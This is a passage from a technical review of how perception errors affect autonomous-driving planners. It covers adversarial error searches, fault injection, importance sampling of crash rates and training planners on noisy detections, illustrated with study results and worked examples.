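A search, by contrast, uses the result of each run to choose which error to try next. If a late detection of an oncoming car shrinks the gap from 5 m to 2 m, the next run can delay the detection a little more. Random sampling estimates how often crashes happen, while a search can show that a crash is possible and which error leads to it.

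A search needs a limit on the errors it may use, because almost any planner will crash if the van disappears from its input for long enough. Fan and colleagues' adversary could shift every input number by a fixed amount, whether or not a real detector would make that error. A more realistic limit has to be based on the errors the detector makes.

### How EMPERROR learns a detector's errors

Hanselmann and colleagues built EMPERROR, a generative model that imitates the camera detectors DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR. It can produce many different sets of reported boxes for the same scene. The team trained each detector on one part of the nuScenes training data, ran it on another part, and trained EMPERROR on the differences between the reported and true boxes in that second part.

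It generates errors in three steps:

1. A network reads the true objects and the road map. It prepares one slot for each real object and 128 more for possible false positives.
2. For each slot, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of 32 numbers. A random draw of these numbers, called a latent code, determines the error. One code might place the van too far away, for example, while another might remove it.
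3. A second network turns the true scene and the codes into a complete set of reported boxes.

Both networks process all the slots together, so an error can depend on neighbouring objects. EMPERROR can therefore produce duplicate boxes, or similar heading errors for a whole row of parked cars. During training, a third network also receives the detector's real output and infers codes that reproduce it. Training brings the first network's distributions close to those codes, so EMPERROR can later generate errors without running the detector.

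Hanselmann and colleagues measured how well EMPERROR imitates a detector by comparing the two at every level of recall (the share of real objects found) and adding up the differences. The table shows the results for DETR3D, and lower numbers are better. The fixed Gaussian model uses the detector's error sizes and miss rates for each class, but ignores the scene. The per-object models predict each object's error from its true state, and the table gives the best result from the six models for each measure.

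| Error model | Precision | Position error | Heading error | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian | 0.082 | 0.479 | 0.453 | 0.601 |
| Best per-object model | 0.052 | 0.116 | 0.059 | 0.204 |
| EMPERROR | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.133 |
| EMPERROR without false-positive slots | 0.051 | 0.115 | 0.056 | 0.182 |

EMPERROR's discrepancy in position error is about a ninth that of fixed Gaussian noise. The best per-object model achieves about 85% of this improvement, so most of the benefit comes from fitting the error to the individual object. The false-positive slots account for nearly all of the rest, since without them EMPERROR does no better on position than the best per-object model. Its advantage also depends on the detector. For StreamPETR, its position discrepancy is 0.109, compared with 0.122 for the better of the two per-object models tested.

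These figures compare averages over a dataset, so they are good evidence that EMPERROR reproduces typical errors but weaker evidence that it reproduces the rare ones that a search for crashes relies on.

### Searching for the harmful error

The search begins with every latent code at its mean, which gives the detector's most typical output for the scene. It then changes the codes step by step to bring the planned path closer to the true position of another road user within the next three seconds. A penalty discourages improbable codes. After each step, the search moves any number in the codes that is more than $k$ standard deviations from its mean back to that limit. Each attempt ends when the planned path hits something or after 100 steps. The search makes up to five attempts per scene, each aimed at a different road user.

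Hanselmann and colleagues applied this to an imitation-learned planner on the nuScenes validation scenes. They trained a separate copy of the planner on each detector's output, so each copy had already adapted to that detector's ordinary mistakes. The table shows the share of scenes in which following the plan would cause a collision.

| Detector | Real detector output | EMPERROR without search | Search, $k$ = 1 | Search, $k$ = 2 | Search, $k$ = 3 |
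|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% | 5.09% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% | 5.27% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% | 5.35% | 6.28% |

The largest relative increase is 85%, for BEVFormer at $k$ = 3, compared with the 3.36% that EMPERROR produces without a search. This is a rise of 2.84 percentage points, so the search turned only about 3% of the otherwise safe scenes into collisions. It found no harmful error within the limit for the other 97%, but such errors may still exist, since a step-by-step search can get stuck.

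The harmful errors mostly changed the planned speed. In some scenes, the planner accelerated or braked suddenly while the traffic around it stood still. Hanselmann and colleagues suggest that this is because most recorded driving goes straight ahead, so the planner has learned to vary its speed much more than its direction.

They also checked whether the harmful errors were unusually large. Even at $k$ = 3, the errors in successful attacks had a median and spread similar to or smaller than those of DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, so the search did not succeed by making large errors everywhere. But a scene may contain dozens of boxes, and one badly misplaced car among many accurate ones would hardly change the overall distribution. The check therefore can't establish that the detector would make that particular error about that particular car.

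The test was open loop, so each collision exists only in a three-second plan, which a real car would soon have replaced. The search also altered single moments, so the errors did not have to last. The planner was a simple prototype, so the collision rates show that such a planner can be vulnerable but do not measure how vulnerable a production planner would be.

### Can a detector score well and still cause a crash?

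In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for errors that cause a collision while the perception output still scores as highly as possible on standard detector measures. In their CARLA simulations, the ego vehicle kept driving after the error and carried out its new plans, while the other cars followed trajectories computed in advance.

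The attacks targeted two planners that were not learned from data, one that optimises its trajectory and one based on the Intelligent Driver Model. Before the attacks, the system was tuned until 100 random draws from a perception error model caused no collision in any scenario.

The search first removes each car from the planner's input for the whole run to find which omissions cause a collision. For those cars, it then shortens the undetected period from both ends until it is barely long enough to cause one. A second phase restores some of the missing detections at random and adds small position and heading errors. It keeps a change only if the perception score rises and the planner's car still crashes.

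The table shows the share of detections missing after each phase. In the second phase, the search maximised a version of the nuScenes detection score that penalised long gaps.

| Scenario | Planner | Missing after phase 1 | Missing after phase 2 | Average position error after phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | Intelligent Driver Model | 37% | 13% | 0.55 m |
| Following a car that overtakes | Intelligent Driver Model | 10% | 4.9% | 0.05 m |
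| Overtaking with oncoming traffic | optimisation | 18% | 0.6% | 0.21 m |
| Right turn | optimisation | 8.6% | 0.7% | 0.14 m |
| Left turn | optimisation | 13% | 0.3% | 0.12 m |

In the left turn, a single missed detection out of 384 was enough to cause a crash when combined with small errors in position and heading. Most of the attacks scored better than 99% of the real detector's results on nuScenes scenes. Car following was much harder to disrupt. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest this is because the planner only has to adjust its speed. This fits the earlier finding that a vehicle directly ahead is enough to make the planner brake.

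The average position errors understate the attacks' severity because the errors cluster around the moments when the cars are close, and the search leaves uninvolved cars almost untouched. If nearly all the position error in the left turn fell on 20 of its 383 detections, each of those would be off by about 2.3 m. In some attacks, successive shifts in position misled the tracker. A detector score doesn't reflect that the errors come at the worst moment and all point the same way.

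Sadeghi and colleagues then randomly disturbed each attack by adding position noise and switching some detections on or off. As the disturbance grew, the share of runs ending in a collision dropped quickly, while the perception score stayed high for longer. Harmful errors are therefore fairly isolated, with many harmless errors around them that have similar perception scores. This explains why 100 random draws missed them, and suggests that any one of them is unlikely to occur on the road.

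### Finding the moments when an error matters

Each closed-loop run takes minutes, so it helps to predict which errors deserve one. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with DriveFI, a tool that corrupts values inside a driving system. They define the car's safety margin as

$$\delta = d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\text{stop}}$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is the distance the car can travel before it hits something and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is its stopping distance. A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it. For example, a car with a margin of 20 m will survive most faults. When another car cuts in and reduces the margin to 2 m, the same fault may cause a crash.

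DriveFI predicts the margin with a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each value in the system depends on the others. Jha and colleagues fitted the network to simulated runs with and without faults. The network can then estimate the effect of a fault one step ahead without running a new simulation. They call this method Bayesian fault injection.

They applied it to Apollo 3.0 in three urban scenarios. Each scenario had 2,400 moments at which any of 41 types of fault could occur, and simulating every combination for one scenario would have taken 615 days. The network selected 561 faults in under four hours, and 460 of them were hazardous in simulation. Those 460 occurred at only 68 of the 7,200 moments across the three scenarios, often when the system first registered a pedestrian or began to brake for one.

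By comparison, 5,000 random injections caused no hazard. This contrast probably overstates the search's advantage, because the two methods drew from different sets of faults. If 460 of the roughly 295,000 combinations are hazardous, 5,000 random draws from that list should include about eight hazardous ones. The random tests included 2,400 runs that flipped bits in the graphics processor's calculations, and the system recovered from most of those.

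Bayesian fault injection is also less specific to perception than the other searches. The most common critical fault was a wrong throttle command (24%), followed by a wrong input to the controller (18%) and a misclassified or missing obstacle (15%). The faults used extreme values, such as full throttle or half the true distance, and the study did not examine how often they would occur. Its most useful result for perception tests is that a brief error is dangerous at very few moments, so a tester should concentrate test runs on those moments.

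### How likely is a failure that a search has found?

Sadeghi and colleagues computed how likely their attacks are under a perception error model. By this measure, most ranked between the 95th and 99th percentiles of real detector output, so the harmful errors look ordinary. This partly answers a developer who may object that almost any system fails under some input, and that a crash with no stated probability gives no reason to change the planner.

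But this kind of likelihood is a density, so the probability of a crash also depends on how many similar errors cause one. Suppose ten independent standard normal numbers describe an error. The density is highest where all ten are zero, yet the chance that all ten fall within 0.05 of zero is only about 1 in 100 trillion. A failure that requires such precision can therefore have a high likelihood and still almost never occur. Sadeghi and colleagues recognise this and conclude that they cannot establish whether the total probability of such failures is dangerously high.

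A limit in standard deviations doesn't establish how likely a failure is either. Structural reliability engineers often estimate the probability of failure from the distance between the mean and the nearest failure. If everything beyond a flat boundary three standard deviations away fails, the probability is about 0.13%. In EMPERROR, however, the limit of $k$ = 3 applies separately to each of 32 numbers per box. If one number moves by three standard deviations, the total distance is 3, but if all 32 do, it is $3\sqrt{32}$, or about 17, and the probability is practically zero. The isolated failures that Sadeghi and colleagues found also suggest small pockets of failure instead of a flat boundary, which would make the true probability even lower.

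### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* can supply an actual probability. The tester makes harmful errors more frequent than they really are, counts the crashes, and gives each crash a smaller weight to correct for this. If $p$ is the true probability of a run's errors and $q$ their probability in the altered test, the estimate is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

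where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the ego vehicle hits the van only if the detector misses it in five particular frames, and each miss has an independent probability of 0.1. The true crash probability is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary runs would most likely contain no crash. The tester now raises the miss probability to 0.5. A crash then happens in one run out of 32, and each crash gets a weight of (0.1/0.5)⁵ = 0.00032. If 33 of 1,000 runs end in a crash, the estimate is

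$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{33 \times 0.00032}{1000} \approx 0.0000106$$

This is close to the true value, with a typical relative error of about 18%. Ordinary sampling would need about 3.2 million runs to be as accurate.

The method fails if the tester changes the wrong frames. Suppose the run has 100 frames, of which only the same five matter, and the tester raises the miss probability to 0.5 in all of them. Each of the other 95 frames multiplies the weight by 0.2 if the detector misses the van and by 1.8 if it doesn't. With about as many misses as detections in those frames, a typical crash now has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ instead of 0.00032. A few runs with huge weights would balance this out, but they almost never appear in the sample, so the estimate is far too low.

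Innes and Ramamoorthy found this problem in the CARLA simulator. Their car followed another at 70 km/h, 15 m behind, until the car in front braked abruptly. Their car made an emergency stop if it detected an obstacle within 10 m, and a gap below 2 m counted as a crash. A small network, trained on a camera detector's results on KITTI, predicted how likely the detector was to find the car ahead in each frame.

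| Method | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random runs | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Miss probability of 50% in every frame | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| The same, with more runs | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive sampling | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The adaptive method ran ten rounds of 100 simulations, and after each round it adjusted the miss probabilities towards those of the most dangerous runs. By the end, it left the detector's accuracy almost unchanged at safe distances and lowered it only where a failure to brake would cause a crash. It produced fewer crashes than the flat 50% rate, but those crashes were far more probable, so its estimate is much more credible. The standard error is still about three quarters of the estimate.

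The error model is the larger source of uncertainty. The network's inputs include the other car's distance, position, rotation, class and occlusion, but not whether the detector missed it in the previous frame. To illustrate how rare crashes can be, Innes and Ramamoorthy describe a detector that misses 1% of frames and must miss 20 in a row for a crash to occur. The probability of that is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the misses are independent, but about 0.0014 if each miss continues into the next frame with a probability of 0.9, as in the earlier pedestrian example. The probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ therefore applies to the modelled detector rather than a real one. Innes and Ramamoorthy state that their method assumes a well-calibrated error model, and that theirs omits weather and time of day.

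### Generating many different failures

Importance sampling also gives too low an estimate if it never produces one kind of failure. For example, if a car can crash by braking late or by swerving wrongly, but the altered test produces only late braking, the estimate leaves out every crash caused by swerving. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images, to produce varied noise sequences that lead to collisions.

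In each training round, the model generates noise sequences, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on the 10% that brought the two cars closest together. The next round starts from these more dangerous sequences. Training requires no recorded crashes or information about how the planner works.

*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) compared the generated failures with those from the three weeks of random runs. Coverage measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variety of the true failures the model reproduces.

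| Where the other car comes from | Collisions with random noise | Collisions with generated noise | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same road as the ego vehicle | 0.00015% | 21% | 0.80 |
| Opposite road | 0.076% | 0.5% | 0.90 |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% | 0.78 |

The model made the rarest collisions about 150,000 times as frequent, but the most common ones only about six times as frequent. Even in its best result, nearly four in five generated sequences caused no collision. For cars from the west, it also failed to reproduce much of the variety in the true failures.

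A faster version of the model generates noise in one step instead of 1,000. For cars from the opposite road, it caused collisions in 2.3% of runs, nearly five times as often as the slower model, but its coverage was only 0.20, compared with 0.90. A tester who compared only the number of crashes would choose the faster version, even though it repeats a few kinds of failure.

The fast version can run while the car drives. Wang and colleagues built a planner that generates possible failures at each step and avoids positions where the other car might then be. It collided in 11 of 130,000 runs, compared with 29 for the Intelligent Driver Model. However, both planners failed to reach their destination within the time limit in about 86% of runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about normal driving.

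### Average-case and worst-case evidence

Two planners can rank in one order when tested with random noise and in the opposite order when tested by searching for errors that cause a crash. For example, one planner may brake a little late under most errors and crash in 2% of noisy runs, while another never crashes in 1,000 noisy runs, but a search finds a narrow set of errors that makes it crash. The second planner is still much safer if those errors occur once in ten million drives, but it may not be if a common situation such as low sun produces them.

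The result also depends on how well the search suits the planner. EMPERROR's search calculates how a small change in each latent number would change the plan, which works for a neural network. If a rule-based planner uses fixed thresholds, small changes may not affect its plan, so the search would have no basis for adjusting the numbers. The planner would then appear safer only because the search failed.

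Perception errors also don't explain every crash. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined the collisions of DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end planner, in NeuroNCAP, a simulated test that puts other vehicles in the planner's way or on a collision course with it. The system had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions, so completely missing it was rarely the cause. Wrong distances, wrong speeds and shorter gaps in detection could still have contributed, because a vehicle counted as detected if the system found it at least half the time at 5 to 35 m.

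A failure found in testing is more informative if the tester checks how often the conditions that cause it occur in practice. Suppose a search shows that the car crashes in a left turn if perception loses an oncoming car for half a second at a distance of 20 to 30 m. The tester can count such gaps in recordings of the real detector's output. If 1,000 recorded left turns with an oncoming car contain 12 such gaps, the failure needs fixing. If they contain none, the true rate could still be up to about 0.3% of such turns, and the tester needs more recordings of that situation.

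## Does training on noisy inputs make planners more robust?

If perception errors make a planner crash in tests, an obvious remedy is to include such errors in its training, so that it can learn which details of its input not to rely on. But this training can also make the planner drive worse on accurate input, and the effect depends on whether the planner learns by imitation or by reinforcement.

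### What noise teaches a planner

Suppose a planner learns by imitation, and training minimises the squared difference between its actions and the expert's. The same reported scene can now come from several different true scenes, and the planner's best choice is the average of what the expert did in them. If the expert's action depends linearly on some quantity, noise in that quantity multiplies the strength of the learned response by

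$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true values in the training data and $\sigma$ that of the noise.

If the noise is 0.5 m and the gap to the vehicle in front varies by 10 m across the training data, the factor is 0.998 and the planner responds to the gap almost as it would without the noise. A cyclist's position across the lane may vary by only 0.5 m, which gives a factor of 0.5. If the cyclist rides 40 cm closer to the middle of the lane and the expert would move over by 40 cm, the planner moves over by only 20 cm. This is the best average response to noisy positions, but it is too weak when the input is accurate.

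### When the expert's reason is missing

Deleting actors during training causes a different problem. Suppose the expert brakes for a pedestrian in 5,000 of 100,000 training frames, and the noise deletes the pedestrian from a fifth of those. In 1,000 frames, the expert then brakes on a street that looks empty. These are only about 1% of the frames that look empty, so the planner would learn to brake very slightly on empty streets, which does little harm.

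The greater danger is that the planner learns to rely on another input in place of the missing pedestrian. In most of those 1,000 frames the expert's car is already slowing down, so a planner that receives the car's acceleration can copy the expert by braking whenever the car is already braking. As in the nuScenes tests with blank images, this shortcut works on recordings but fails in closed loop.

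Planners trained by imitation can learn such shortcuts even without added noise. *DriveMLP* (2026) found that giving an imitation-learned planner the ego vehicle's state lowered its closed-loop score on nuPlan from 61.3 to 54.8, while the same kind of information raised the score of a planner trained by reinforcement learning from 78.8 to 90.4. Deleting actors increases the incentive for an imitation-learned planner to rely on ego motion.

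The length of the gap also matters. If the planner reads five frames and the pedestrian is missing from one, it can learn to brake despite the gap, because the other four frames still show why the expert braked. If she is missing from all five, the input contains no reason for the expert's braking.

Some training methods change the driving situation instead of the planner's description of it. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) moves the ego vehicle off its recorded path, renders new camera images and generates a new demonstration from that position, where the recorded one would be wrong. A perception error leaves the real situation unchanged, so the expert's action is still right, but the planner's input may not contain the information that explains it.

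### The nuPlan experiment

Karnchanachari and colleagues directly tested training on noisy inputs in 2024. They measured how far the detections a car makes while driving differ from nuPlan's offline labels, then imitated those detections by adding uniform noise of matching variance to the actors' positions, headings and sizes. They compared two versions of UrbanDriver, an imitation-learned planner, in closed loop with reactive traffic.

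| Version | Clean input | Noisy input | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean detections | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Trained on noisy detections | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

The noise-trained version's performance dropped less when the input became noisy, but it drove worse than the other version on both clean and noisy input. A tester who compared only the drops would choose the worse planner. If both drops grew in proportion to the noise, the noise would have to be about 3.5 times as large before the noise-trained version drove better. This figure is rough because the scores are rounded to two decimals.

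Karnchanachari and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that accurate labels are valuable. It fits the idea that noise weakens useful responses, but the experiment didn't test that explanation. If the noise was resampled in every frame, it would also have given the actors false speeds, and the planner may have learned to rely too little on their motion. Each version has only one score per condition, so part of the difference could come from chance in training. The noise included no missed detections or false positives, so the experiment didn't test training on those errors.

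### Predictors that learn from damaged input

Muñoz Sánchez, Silvas and colleagues (2023) got more encouraging results with trajectory predictors, which forecast other road users' paths but don't drive. In *Robustness Benchmark of Road User Trajectory Prediction Models for Automated Driving*, they altered recorded Waymo data to reproduce three problems they had seen when running such models in a real vehicle. They removed the road map, removed all of the road user's past except the latest observation (to mimic a late detection), or turned the road user's last heading by 90 degrees. They then retrained each model on the original data plus an altered copy.

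The table gives the average distance, in metres, between the true path and the closest predicted path over eight seconds. The LSTM is a simple network that receives only the actor's own motion, size and type. The other two also receive the map and the surrounding traffic.

| Model | Damage | Clean input, before / after retraining | Damaged input, before / after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotionCNN | no map | 1.39 / 1.35 | 2.93 / 1.59 |
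| MultiPath++ | no map | 1.34 / 1.56 | 2.30 / 1.81 |
| LSTM | late detection | 5.16 / 5.17 | 9.44 / 9.37 |
| MotionCNN | late detection | 1.39 / 1.34 | 3.96 / 1.75 |
| MultiPath++ | late detection | 1.34 / 1.28 | 2.49 / 2.40 |
| LSTM | wrong heading | 5.16 / 5.39 | 23.45 / 6.30 |
| MotionCNN | wrong heading | 1.39 / 1.45 | 18.74 / 1.46 |
| MultiPath++ | wrong heading | 1.34 / 1.33 | 20.70 / 1.31 |

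The study summarises this as error increases of up to 1,444.8% before retraining and up to 87.5% afterwards, but the two figures come from different perception errors. The 1,444.8% increase occurred when MultiPath++ was given a wrong heading, and retraining removed it completely. The 87.5% increase occurred when MultiPath++ was given late detections. It was 85.8% before retraining, so retraining did not help.

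The heading error was probably easy to correct for because it was always the same 90 degrees. These models rotate the whole scene to match the actor's heading, so a network trained on many scenes turned by 90 degrees can learn to turn them back. Random heading errors would be a harder test.

A late detection removes information, but the remaining input evidently allowed better forecasts than MultiPath++ learned to make. MotionCNN reached an error of 1.75 m, compared with 2.40 m for MultiPath++, although its input images don't contain the actor's current speed.

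Retraining had little effect on performance with clean input in most cases, and sometimes improved it slightly. Keeping the original data in the training set may have helped, and mixing clean and noisy detections would be worth trying with UrbanDriver. The exception was MultiPath++ trained with missing maps, whose error on clean input rose by 16%. The study reports that losing the map then raised its error by another 16%, which put it 35% above the original model's error on clean input.

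### Noise in reinforcement learning and self-play

Reinforcement learning rewards a planner for what happens in the true scene, so training doesn't need an expert action that matches the corrupted input. The planner can learn a different response to the same noise than one trained to imitate an expert.

Suppose a car at 14 m/s has to stop for an obstacle that is equally likely to be 20 or 30 m away, and the planner's input is the same in both cases. Ignoring reaction time, the car needs to brake at 4.9 m/s² to stop within 20 m and 3.3 m/s² to stop within 30 m. An imitation-learned planner that averages these rates brakes at 4.1 m/s² and needs 24 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle if it is 20 m away, unless later frames correct the error. A planner trained by reinforcement learning, with a much larger penalty for crashing than for stopping early, learns to brake at 4.9 m/s² or harder. Reinforcement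 learning can therefore teach a planner to leave a safety margin when its input is uncertain, though too much noise could make the car drive too slowly.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, includes a planner trained by reinforcement learning on the true state of simulated traffic. In its self-play version, the same network drives the ego vehicle and up to ten others. The team trained variants with and without three disturbances: dropping parts of the actors' history, adding noise to the vehicle dynamics, and making vehicles ahead brake suddenly. Only the first resembles a perception error. Some variants also used another form of data augmentation.

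The table shows nuPlan scores averaged over replayed and reactive traffic, with the number of scenarios in each test set.

| Added in training | Val14 (1,118) | Test14-hard (272) | Test14-random (261) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.5 | 89.5 | 95.3 | 93.1 |
| Three disturbances | 94.4 | 88.2 | 94.2 | 92.3 |
| Augmentation | 94.6 | 88.2 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Both | 94.8 | 87.8 | 94.6 | 92.4 |

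The variant without any additions had the best mean, but this is weak evidence that the disturbances harm clean driving. On the largest test set they made almost no difference. On Test14-hard they lowered the score by 1.3 points, equivalent to failing completely in three or four more scenarios. When augmentation was already in use, adding the disturbances slightly raised the mean.

All of these tests also used clean input, so they could measure only how much the disturbances hurt performance, not whether they help with perception errors. For its real cars, the team did include such errors by training the planner on its own recordings and mixing in what the cars' perception systems had output at the time. This gives the planner realistic errors, including ones that a tester might not think of. However, once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the recorded errors no longer match what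 its sensors would detect. The report describes a drive on a crowded city road but doesn't compare the planner with a version trained without the recorded errors.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained self-play planners for eventual use in Tartu, Estonia. Their planners receive accurate positions and speeds for up to 63 nearby objects. The team calls this a fundamental limitation and writes that training for real roads must include occlusions and detection noise. They have not yet tried this, so their study does not show whether such training works.

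The two designs might also respond differently to training on noisy inputs. One keeps a memory across frames, while the other receives only the current frame. If a pedestrian disappears behind a van, the design without memory has no record that she was there a moment ago, however often its training includes such gaps.

### Passing uncertainty to the planner

Training on noisy inputs gives a planner one general level of caution. If the perception system instead output an uncertainty for each detection, the planner could leave more room only around the uncertain ones.

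Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, built a planner that uses such information. It calculates its path by optimisation and isn't learned, but it relies on learned forecasts of where other road users will be. Each forecast comes with an error range, and the planner stays out of the area that contains the actor with a chosen probability $p$. If the standard deviation $\sigma$ is the same in every direction, the extra distance it keeps, on top of the vehicles' own size, is

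$$r = \sigma\sqrt{-2\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p$ = 95%, this is 1.2 m when $\sigma$ is 0.5 m and 3.7 m when it is 1.5 m.

The team compared forecasts from two closely related networks, HAICU and Trajectron++. Only HAICU can take in the probabilities that an actor is a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The baseline assumed everything moves at constant velocity. The table gives nuPlan scores and standard errors for tests with reactive traffic.

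| Source of the forecasts | Looking 3 s ahead | Looking 8 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| HAICU | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| Constant velocity | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

HAICU's lead over Trajectron++ at eight seconds is too large to be due to chance, but its lead over constant velocity could be. The larger problem is that nuPlan contains no class probabilities. HAICU was trained on another dataset that does, but it had no class uncertainty to pass on during these drives. The result may show that training with class probabilities improves forecasts, but it can't show that a planner drives better when perception output includes uncertainty.

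Shah and colleagues attribute HAICU's success to better-calibrated forecasts, meaning that its error ranges match its actual errors more closely, but one of their measures doesn't support this. On nuPlan, HAICU's calibration error was slightly higher than the other network's at three seconds and the same at eight. HAICU did assign a higher probability to the paths that road users actually took, which may matter more to this planner.

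Cutting HAICU's variances to a quarter raised the car's progress from 60% to 70% of the human driver's, but shortened the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Multiplying the variances by five lowered the overall score from 0.73 to 0.64. Overstated uncertainty can therefore make driving worse, just as too much noise in training can. Error ranges also do not help when perception misses a pedestrian altogether.

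### Does robustness carry over to other errors?

Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues warn that a model trained on known kinds of damage may behave erratically on other kinds. They didn't test this, since they evaluated each retrained model only on clean data and on the damage it was trained on.

Training on errors that last across frames should carry over better than training on errors that change every frame. Suppose a planner trains with independent position errors in each frame, whose standard deviation is 2 m, and learns to average five frames. The remaining error is about 0.9 m, and a margin of 1.8 m covers nearly all cases. If perception then places a van 2 m too far away in every frame, averaging does not reduce the error, and the 1.8 m margin is too small. A planner trained on lasting errors would have to learn a larger margin, which should also protect it against errors that change every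 frame.

The results of *Shift & Drift* fit this expectation. The imitation-learned planners that lost so much performance under drifting noise had been trained to recover from disturbed positions. The study suggests that CaRL, the reinforcement-learning planner that was more resilient, learned to recover from the random actions it tried during training. *DriveMLP* shows a similar contrast between reinforcement and imitation learning, but only in a few example scenes.

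Sisask and colleagues found that varying vehicle dynamics during training helped their planners drive in CARLA, a simulator where cars respond to commands in a more complex way. They varied the strength of each simulated car's steering and acceleration by up to 10% without giving the planner the changed values. Planners trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, while those trained with it could drive there, though still poorly. Because this result concerns vehicle dynamics, it only suggests that training with varied perception errors might have a similar benefit.

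Planners trained on a detector's real output can still be vulnerable to perception errors. EMPERROR imitates detectors, and its search found harmful combinations of errors even for planners trained on the output of those same detectors. Such combinations are rare in ordinary training data.

A planner could also adapt while it drives, so its developers wouldn't have to predict every kind of noise. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* tried this with seven end-to-end planners under strong Gaussian noise on NAVSIM. Adaptation raised their scores by 9.3% on average, but one planner gained 30% and the other six averaged 5.9%. The 30% gain is hard to explain, because that planner's collision, road-keeping and progress scores didn't change and its time-to-collision score rose by only 0.6 points.

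None of these studies trained a planner on one type of perception error and measured its driving under another. A direct test would train four copies of the same planner: one on clean input, one with fresh position noise, one with lasting position errors and one with persistent missed detections. Each copy would drive the same closed-loop scenarios under all four conditions. Each would also need several training runs, because the differences could be as small as the few hundredths of a point in the nuPlan experiment. The test has to be closed loop because open-loop error can hide the benefit of such training. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), leaving out camera augmentation made closed-loop driving significantly worse but barely changed the distance between the planned and recorded paths.
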